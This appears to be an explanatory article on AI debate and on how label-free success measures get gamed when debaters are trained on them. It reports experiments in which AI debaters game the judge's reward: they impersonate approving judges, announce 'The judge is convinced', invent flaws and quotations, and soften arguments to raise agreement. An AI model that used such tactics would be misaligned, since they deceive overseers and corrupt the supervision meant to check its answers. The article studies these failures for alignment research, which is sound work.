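# Training AI debaters on judge agreement, consistency and invariance: how success measures without an answer key get gamed

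## AI debate, success measures without an answer key, and Goodhart's law

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two models, the debaters, argue over a question before a judge. The judge, who may be a person or another model, gives a verdict on which debater made the better case. The judge is usually weaker than the debaters, because the method is meant for cases where supervisors cannot check a system's answer without help.

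When a question has a known correct answer (ground truth), researchers can test debate by counting how often the verdict is right. Many of the questions on which people most want advice have no answer key, so researchers use label-free measures, which they compute from debates and verdicts alone. They measure whether several judges agree, whether a second run gives the same verdict, and whether the verdict stays the same after changes that should not matter, such as the debaters trading places. These scores are informative as long as nobody optimizes for them. Once developers train or select debaters to score well, the scores can rise while the answers get no better or even get worse, which is called reward hacking.

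### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, perhaps after being told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The verdict determines each debater's win reward, which is a reward for persuading the judge. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes the model more likely to argue as the winner did. One model can play both sides, in which case every improvement in its arguments also gives it a stronger opponent.

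In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, recommend a holiday destination. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater looks for the point that would defeat the other's answer, so the exchange narrows to a single dispute that the judge can settle without weighing everything there is to say about the two places.

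All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy. They supported it with an analogy from the theory of computation, in which the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays practical as problems grow). This judge can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking proposed answers on its own. If it judges a debate between perfect players instead, it can handle everything in PSPACE, which also includes problems such as perfect play in a board game with a limit on turns.

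Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only a few pixels of each picture. One debater named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The researchers could calculate these percentages because every picture came with its correct label.

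### Questions with no answer key

Later experiments have mostly used tasks with labels. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose programming and logic puzzles so that they could audit the verdicts, and they treat it as a hypothesis that their findings transfer to fields where answers are harder to check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on mathematics, but their intended uses include subjective value judgments and trade-offs.

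One question of that second sort is whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre at rush hour. One debater argues for the charge and the other against. They dispute forecasts of how far traffic will fall and which streets will take the diverted cars. The city will either introduce the charge or not, so nobody will be able to compare both outcomes. Even with a complete record of both, two residents who accept every number can disagree about whether faster buses for many people justify a daily charge for a hospital cleaner who works shifts and has to drive. In questions of strategy, outcomes also depend on luck and on how rivals respond, so they don't reliably show whether a decision was sound.

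### Agreement, consistency and invariance

Suppose n judges read the same debate about the charge, and a of them vote for it and b against. Judge agreement is the share in the larger camp:

agreement = max(a, b) / n

Four votes to one gives 0.8. The scale starts higher than one might expect, since five judges who toss coins average about 0.69.

Verdict consistency is the chance that two repeated verdicts match. If the judge favours the charge with probability p on any one run, and the runs are independent, then

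consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.9 this comes to 0.82, and it reaches its minimum of 0.5 when the judge is equally likely to favor either side. Researchers may repeat only the judging, with the transcript fixed, or repeat the whole debate, so that variation in the debaters' arguments also affects the result.

Invariance is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as a swap of sides, order or wording:

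invariance = (debates with the same verdict before and after the change) / (all debates)

"The same verdict" means the same answer, so a judge who supports the charge when its advocate speaks first must also support it when the advocate speaks second. A judge who always sides with the last speaker scores zero when the speaking order is swapped.

Irving and colleagues had already suggested similar checks. They thought a majority vote among several judges might help with judges who believe what they want to hear, and they proposed running a debate twice, switching who goes first, to cancel any advantage from speaking order.

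On a question with one right answer, a low score on any of these measures proves that some verdicts are wrong. If five judges split four to one, at least one of them is mistaken whichever side is right, so the judges' average error rate cannot be lower than 1 − agreement. A verdict that flips on a second run, or when the debaters trade places, was wrong one of the two times. A verdict on a value question may not be right or wrong, but if it depends on who spoke last, it is still not based on the arguments.

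High scores support a weaker inference. If three judges each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, they will all be right 34.3% of the time and all be wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is almost thirteen times as likely to be right as wrong. That ratio depends on the mistakes being independent, which may not be true of AI judges. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of debates with language models, reports that frontier models often agree strongly as judges, partly because some belong to the same model family, and that accuracy estimates from consensus did not reliably match the official scores. The three formulas also don't include the right answer, so a panel that favoured the charge whatever the debaters said would score a perfect 1 on all of them.

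These measures are still useful in ordinary evaluation, where nobody is optimizing for them. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) compares a structured method of group reasoning with free-form debate. Judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 20 outputs, and all three ranked the structured method higher. Four outputs per method is a small sample, but because the judges agreed, one judge's quirk is unlikely to explain the ranking. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 300 moral and other subjective questions, for which they could not compute judge accuracy. To find out what each model believed before debating, they asked it every question five times and then reworded the questions. They dropped the questions on which any model changed its stance, which left 145. Where the debate format allowed it,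 they also swapped the order in which the judge saw the arguments.

The debaters' own confidence would be a poor substitute for such checks. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates between AI models on six policy motions and privately asked each debater after every speech how likely it was to win. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%, although only one could win.

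### How a measure becomes a target

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a reward, and an algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the policy learns from its own current outputs. The outputs being scored therefore change as training goes on.

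In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n outputs, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's parameters. It is easy to set up, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for training.

Both methods move behaviour away from its starting point. The usual yardstick for the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities part. For best-of-n selection the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 6 for n = 1,000. A KL penalty charges the policy for this distance, so that training maximises

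average reward − λ × KL(trained model, starting model)

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the ideal solution, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. The larger λ is, the less the reward shifts the model from its original behaviour. The penalty for moving away from that behaviour is the same whether the change is good or bad.

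The most explicit way to train on a label-free measure is to use it as the reward. Developers might reward both debaters according to the share of judges in the majority, or reward them for verdicts that stay the same when the debaters swap sides.

It can also enter when developers choose a checkpoint, one of the copies of a model saved during training. With ground truth, they would keep the most accurate copy. Kenton and colleagues point out that without labels nobody can identify the best moment to stop. A team working on the congestion charge might instead keep the checkpoint with the highest judge agreement. If it has 40 checkpoints, it is doing best-of-40 selection on whole models, even if agreement was never part of the reward.

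Choosing a protocol or prompt works the same way and is easier to overlook. Kenton and colleagues tried three word limits for the critic (the debater who attacks the proposed answer), two versions of the critic's instructions, and debates with and without a rebuttal. Combining all these options would give twelve designs. They had an answer key for comparing designs. A team without one that tries all twelve and adopts the design with the most consistent verdicts has optimised for consistency, even if it never rewarded a debater for it. This selection is a weaker form of optimisation than training because the designs do not adapt to the measure, but the winner's score still tends to overstate its quality, and more so when the team tries more designs.

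### The four forms of Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the better-known wording, about measures that become targets, to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the term covers.

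| Form | What goes wrong | Example in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise | The debate with the highest agreement is partly the one whose judges happened to vote alike |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur under conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | Clear arguments tend to produce agreement, but total agreement may mean that one side barely argued |
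| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | Showing each judge the other judges' votes raises agreement and adds no evidence |
| Adversarial | An agent with different aims manipulates the measure | A debater with a weak case learns a phrase that every judge wrongly trusts |

The regressional form is unavoidable and fairly mild. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the case in which a measured score equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected true gain is then the measured gain multiplied by

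variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When true quality and noise have equal variances, on average half of any apparent improvement is real, so true quality still rises with the score. True quality falls as the score rises only if one of the other mechanisms applies or the noise has a differently shaped distribution.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. A panel of judges that is sound on nearly every transcript but completely fooled by a few would have such a tail, and training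 is an efficient way of finding those few.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, argues that the four forms of Goodhart's law appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Picking the best of eight debates is weak optimisation, so a pilot study that does this can show no problems and still offer little guidance about a long training run on the same measure.

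### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues also measured how the damage develops. When developers train a model on human feedback, they first fit a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the main model against those predictions. Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons to serve as imperfect proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

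The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α represents the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the optimum erases the gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. It acted like early stopping, although they warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

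The decline is common but not universal. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of experiments in small simulated environments and found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of them. In language models, the problem has persisted as methods changed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation in training on human feedback, in direct training on preferences, and in selection among finished outputs.

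The curves of 2022 came from GPT-3-era models and left one question open, namely how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues took it up in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n selection with n as high as 8,192. They found that the best achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL distance. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. Once K passes log M, roughly speaking, further optimisation yields no more true gain and risks a loss. Data helps slowly, too. On the bare formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. And in their theoretical model the ceiling is zero when M is zero, however hard the developer optimises. The same reasoning suggests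 that pressure on judge agreement cannot extract more about the merits of a congestion charge than the judges' votes contain in the first place.

In each of these experiments, the researchers had a true score to plot beside the proxy, so they could see the true score start to fall. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern with an AI judge in place of a reward model. When the judge was the only source of reward for a single model doing mathematics, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and an opposing debater held off the decline. A team training debaters on the congestion charge would have no true score to plot, only the rising proxy.

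## What debaters learn when the reward is the judge's verdict

Researchers can find out what such a team would miss by training debaters on questions with known answers and withholding those answers during training. The debaters then learn from verdicts alone, as they would on the congestion charge. After training, the researchers use the answers to check whether the models that win more are also right more often.

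In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater was rewarded according to the judge's confidence in its side.

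By the end of training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy had risen by 4 percentage points. A second model, trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent, also won more often, but the judge became no more accurate. The debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the second model seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first.

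Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so training could improve how the model argued but not which answer it gave. Developers usually care more about the answer. Later experiments therefore let one debater, the proposer, give its own answer, and test whether these answers improve with training.

### A weaker judge as the only source of reward

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the fullest test. Their policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved a competition-style mathematics problem as proposer, then read the solution as critic and argued that it was wrong. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with fixed parameters, which solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, which imitates a future in which developers use an older model to supervise a newer one.

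Both debaters reasoned in private and showed the judge only their finished text. The judge then voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The proposer's win reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The team compared debate with a single-player baseline, in which the same judge rewarded a proposer who faced no critic. They also trained a model on the true answers, as a rough ceiling. On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at one problem as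 independent.

The larger difference came after the peaks, when the baseline's accuracy fell even as its reward rose. With a critic, the reward rose less and accuracy stayed close to its peak. For a team that cannot tell when to stop training, that stability matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks.

Falling accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge has become easier to fool. To measure that, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares verdicts with the truth and counts all four possible outcomes:

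MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.63. Later, the proposer has learned to sound more certain, and the judge accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.94 and the MCC has dropped to 0.29, although the number of correct solutions is still 70. Accuracy would understate the judge's decline, because a judge that accepted everything would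 still be right 70% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

### How the proposer and critic changed

In one problem from the baseline runs, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

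The proposer's text also included approving comments that it attributed to a judge and an opponent, although this run had no opponent. The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer. About 90% of solutions impersonated others in this way by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge's parameters never changed, the proposer's texts must have caused this.

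Such tricks also carried over to new problems. The policy earned much more reward on its training problems than on unseen ones when it was rewarded for true answers, but the difference was far smaller when the AI judge gave the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable errors on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

When the proposer faced a critic, it did not develop the same hacking behaviours, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Some of its objections were decisive. In one debate, it showed that the expression could never reach the proposer's minimum, and the judge agreed after working through the algebra. In another, it claimed that a correct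 solution contradicted itself, but the judge checked the claim and rejected it.

One version of the critic's instructions told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against them. The critic often conceded early in training, but later it rarely did under either version, because conceding earned no reward.

Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic in principle. They plan for developers to deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues one side whatever the facts. They were less happy with its style, which included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

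Win rates don't show whether the debaters are still learning, because if the proposer and critic improve at the same pace, each keeps winning about as often as before. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, in which a debater from one checkpoint faces opponents from slightly earlier and later ones. A proposer that has improved should beat the critic of an earlier checkpoint more often than its predecessor did. Cross-play needs no answer key, but it measures only whether a debater has become better at winning. By this test the critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about 40%, after which accuracy levelled off too. The researchers saw no clear cycles in which each side kept abandoning and rediscovering the same tactics.

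### When the critic wins too often

The good results depended on word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic's texts grew longer, the judge favoured the longer texts, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. However, the limits prevent the critic from fully explaining some real errors, which take more than 150 words.

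They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, against a weaker judge. There the critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language. In a version with more turns, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct proposals more and more often, but the proposals still kept getting more accurate.

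These two trends are compatible because a proposer learns from the difference in reward between its better and worse attempts. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a harsher critic lowers these rates to 50% and 10%. If 80% of the answers are correct, the share of right verdicts falls from 82% to 58%. But a correct answer earns 0.4 more on average than a wrong one in both cases, so training still favours correct answers. If the critic wins every debate, both rates are zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from, which may be why accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits.

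The experiments differed in several ways that could explain why only one of them kept the judge reliable:

| | Kenton and colleagues | The Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard competition mathematics | An easier set that the model had largely mastered |
| Policy | Free to reason at length in private | Private reasoning cut to 768 tokens, a few hundred words |
| Critic | At most 150 words | No comparably tight limit |
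| Verdicts during training | Stayed reliable for much longer | Became less reliable |
| Accuracy of proposals | Rose, then held | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues stress the first two differences. They think the other team had to handicap its model because the problems were easier. A critic that can already distinguish right answers from wrong ones may have little left to learn except persuasion. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the word limit could matter just as much.

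How much a misled judge matters depends on what people want from the debate. Developers who keep only the proposer and discard the debates can tolerate some bad verdicts, but a city council that will act on a verdict about the congestion charge cannot.

### What the judge has to be able to do

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately, had to answer in fewer than fifty words, and could hardly have solved the problems by itself. In the baseline, the proposer again hacked the judge quickly, with remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate under the standard judge.

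The debates were poor. The critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer answered with capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after seeing a rebuttal. A rebuttal brought no benefit with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer soon ignored its instructions because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts were worse than in the ordinary debates, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. Here too, the answers improved even though the verdicts were unreliable.

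Elasky and colleagues studied what a judge needs to benefit from a critic, using untrained debaters on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the judge endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect answers, and made no difference in the other two.

The pairs that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in only 16–31% when a critic joined in, because it began to summarise the two speakers instead. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later article on this work, adds that the unsuccessful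 judges made elementary arithmetic mistakes even when they did check. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests a test developers could run before any training.

Rebuttals again rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Arnesen and colleagues also found that judges were just as accurate after one round of speeches, before either side could answer the other. Most of the benefit in these two experiments seems to come from hearing an independent second view. The rebuttal that helped the weakened judge is an exception, but it appeared only in training, where a critic had learned to bluff.

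People may make better use of debates than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people and AI models judged debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most AI judges showed no comparable gain. The debaters were not trained against these judges, so the results provide little evidence about how well either group would judge a debater that had learned its weaknesses.

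### Whether the critic needs training too

The original argument for debate relies on both sides improving together. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 using best-of-n selection in place of training, which takes more compute. For each question, the researchers drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a judge scored every resulting debate. They could then strengthen either side separately by selecting from more of its texts.

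If a pool holds N solutions and a solution ranks k-th from the bottom, best-of-n selection picks it with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

For the top solution out of 50, this probability rises from 2% at n = 1 to about 18% at n = 10. The critic's selection favours the critiques that hurt the proposer most, and the proposer's selection then favours the solutions that score best against those critiques.

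When the researchers selected solutions on the judge's score alone, the proposer won more often but became less accurate on programming problems. On grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the overfitting in programming and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but made results worse on proofs. A critic selected for its success against the proposer did not do measurably better than one that was only prompted.

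Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline in their runs. The difference in method may explain the conflict. Best-of-n selection can only choose among things the model already says, and it treats each question separately. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn a trick that works on a fixed critic for every question, as the baseline proposer learned impersonation. Neither result is conclusive. Kenton and colleagues' runs were preliminary, and Arcadia Alignment's main comparison used only 28 questions, since each took more than 50,000 model calls. The Arcadia researchers say they could have missed a small benefit.

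*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes giving the two sides different tasks, to deal with arguments whose flawed step is too hard for anyone to find. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one to examine further, ideally the one whose estimate is most wrong. The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

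In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained such a pair on reading-comprehension questions, with five estimator updates to each prover update. They report that the models exploited weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour, and they blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach. Their measurements support a simpler reading, that the prover barely changed, because its KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its guesses stayed near 50% in the transcript they print. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the smaller claims they produced often had little to do with the original one.

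The experiment also provides little evidence about rewards from a judge, because the training signal came from a much stronger model's true-or-false labels. It does show that a game with good theoretical properties can fail simply because the players never learn to play it.

### Agreement between judges during training

None of these papers reports figures on how judge agreement or verdict consistency changed as the debaters trained. Kenton and colleagues had one judge vote eight times on each debate, which measures consistency, but they published only averages. An average of 0.5 could mean that the judge split four to four on every debate, or that the proposer won half the debates unanimously and lost the other half unanimously.

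Once the proposer wins most of the votes, any further rise in its reward also raises the lowest possible consistency. For a given average chance R of a vote for the proposer, consistency is lowest when every debate has that same chance, so the formula for a single debate, R² + (1 − R)², gives the minimum. At R = 0.7, the minimum is 0.58. A team that tracked consistency in the single-player baseline would therefore probably have seen it improve as the answers got worse.

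Arnesen and colleagues come closest to measuring agreement between different judges. They scored their checkpoints again with GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.51 for models trained without an opponent, which suggests that those models had learned what worked on one particular judge. The comparison concerns which checkpoints argue best, and two judges can agree on that while disagreeing about many individual debates. It also doesn't show what would happen if agreement became part of the reward.

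### How far opposed incentives protect a judge

A critic that gains from exposing errors protects a judge against the proposer. In Kenton and colleagues' work, it prevented the crudest tricks and kept accuracy from falling, even when the judge was too weak to solve the problems. This protection depends on real opposition, so it would disappear if both debaters shared one reward. It also does much less to restrain the critic, which can exploit the same judge. To restrain the critic, the researchers had to impose a word limit, and they could tell that it worked because they had an answer key.

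A team working on the congestion charge would notice if the critic won every debate. A 60% win rate would be harder to interpret, since it could reflect good objections or effective bluffing. In mathematics, the judge could often settle an objection by redoing a calculation. But the objection that a hospital cleaner has to drive to work is valid, and the judge still has to decide how much weight it deserves. A critic can find a valid objection of this sort to any policy, so finding one does not show that the proposal is wrong.

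Kenton and colleagues share this doubt. They warn that on questions without an objective answer, it may be much harder for an AI judge to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments, and they call transfer to such questions the most critical open problem. They suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a substitute for the truth while training smaller models. That would reveal when debaters had learned to fool the smaller judge, but any argument that misled both judges would still look like a success.

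## Why rewarding judge agreement can stop debaters from disagreeing

A critic protects the judge from being misled because it gains when the proposer loses. But judge agreement gives both debaters the same score. If four of five judges vote together, each debater scores 0.8, whichever one the four preferred. Adding agreement to the reward therefore gives the debaters a shared interest in getting the judges to agree, and the easiest way to do that may be to argue less.

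### When softening pays better than contesting

This invented example shows how the incentives work. Five judges read each debate about city policy, and a debater's win reward is its share of their votes. Each debater can contest, by attacking the other side's strongest points, or soften, by stating its own case mildly and leaving those points unanswered.

If both contest, the judges split three to two, and each debater comes out ahead equally often. If only one softens, four judges vote for its opponent. If both soften, the judges learn little from the debate, and all five fall back on an opinion they already shared, which favours each debater on half of the questions. Each debater receives

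reward = (1 − w) × win + w × agreement

where w is the weight on agreement.

| Debater | Opponent | Win | Agreement | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | Contests | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Softens | Contests | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Contests | Softens | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Softens | Softens | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If the opponent contests, a debater earns 0.5 + 0.1w by contesting and 0.2 + 0.6w by softening. If the opponent softens, the debater earns 0.8 by contesting and 0.5 + 0.5w by softening. In both cases softening earns 0.5w − 0.3 more than contesting, so it is the better reply once w exceeds 0.6. The debaters don't have to communicate to reach this outcome, because each learns to soften from its own rewards.

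When w is below 0.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At w = 0.5, each debater gets 0.75 if both soften and 0.55 if both contest. But if both are softening, either one can raise its own reward to 0.80 by switching to contesting. Training each debater on its own reward should therefore keep them arguing.

Selecting among whole debates removes that safeguard. The two win shares add up to one, so the debaters' average reward is 0.5 × (1 − w) + w × agreement, which rises with agreement whenever w is above zero. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest average reward therefore favours softening even at w = 0.1.

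The threshold of 0.6 depends on how much of the vote a debater loses by softening. In the example, it loses 0.3 of the vote and adds 0.2 to agreement. If it lost only 0.1 of the vote, softening would increase its reward whenever w was above 1/3. If a real argument helped the judges settle their differences, agreement would be highest when both debaters contested, so rewarding agreement would encourage them to argue.

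Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains opposed debaters on agreement between judges, so these quantities are unknown for real debaters. The nearest result is in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), where training agents on their own consensus raised the share of examples on which three agents fully agreed from 13.4% to 43.4%. Those agents had no opposing sides to defend. Older and more direct evidence comes from people who earn rewards for matching one another.

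### What people report when matching pays

Researchers often collect reports that nobody can check, such as image labels or restaurant ratings. Peer prediction schemes address this by paying each person based on how their report compares with other people's. In the simplest scheme, two people earn a reward if their reports match.

The ESP game collected labels for more than a hundred million images by showing two strangers the same picture and having them type words until they had both typed the same one. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, found that players preferred general words. Someone who recognised an oak had little reason to type "oak", since the partner was more likely to type "tree" or "green". Of 496 images with the label "guy", 81% also had the label "man".

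The researchers then wrote a program that played without the image. It predicted what people would type next using only the words that earlier players had matched on, which the game no longer accepted. It matched its human partner on 69% of images. The labels were true, but a reader could have guessed many of them without the image. Google's version of the game already gave more points for specific words, but this made little difference. In 95% of cases, a program that tried to maximize points chose the same first word as one that tried to maximize matches.

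Waggoner and Chen (2014) explain this pattern in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* by proving that rewards for matching can reliably elicit only what the players know in common. For example, a player who recognizes a woodcock types "bird" in case the other player doesn't recognize it. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no scheme without verification can guarantee more specific answers unless it makes assumptions about what each player knows.

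One of their examples, adapted here for two judges who are rewarded when their verdicts match, shows how bad the result can be. Answer A is right on 40% of the questions and answer B on 60%. Ruth can always tell which is right. Omar can tell that B is right on 25% of the questions. On the rest he can't tell, so he says A, which is right slightly more often there (40% of all questions, against 35% for B). When Ruth sees that B is right, she expects Omar to say A more often than B (35% of all questions, against 25%), so she says A to match him. She now says A on every question, and Omar's best reply is to do the same. They agree every time and are wrong on 60% of the questions, including the 25% where both know that the answer is B.

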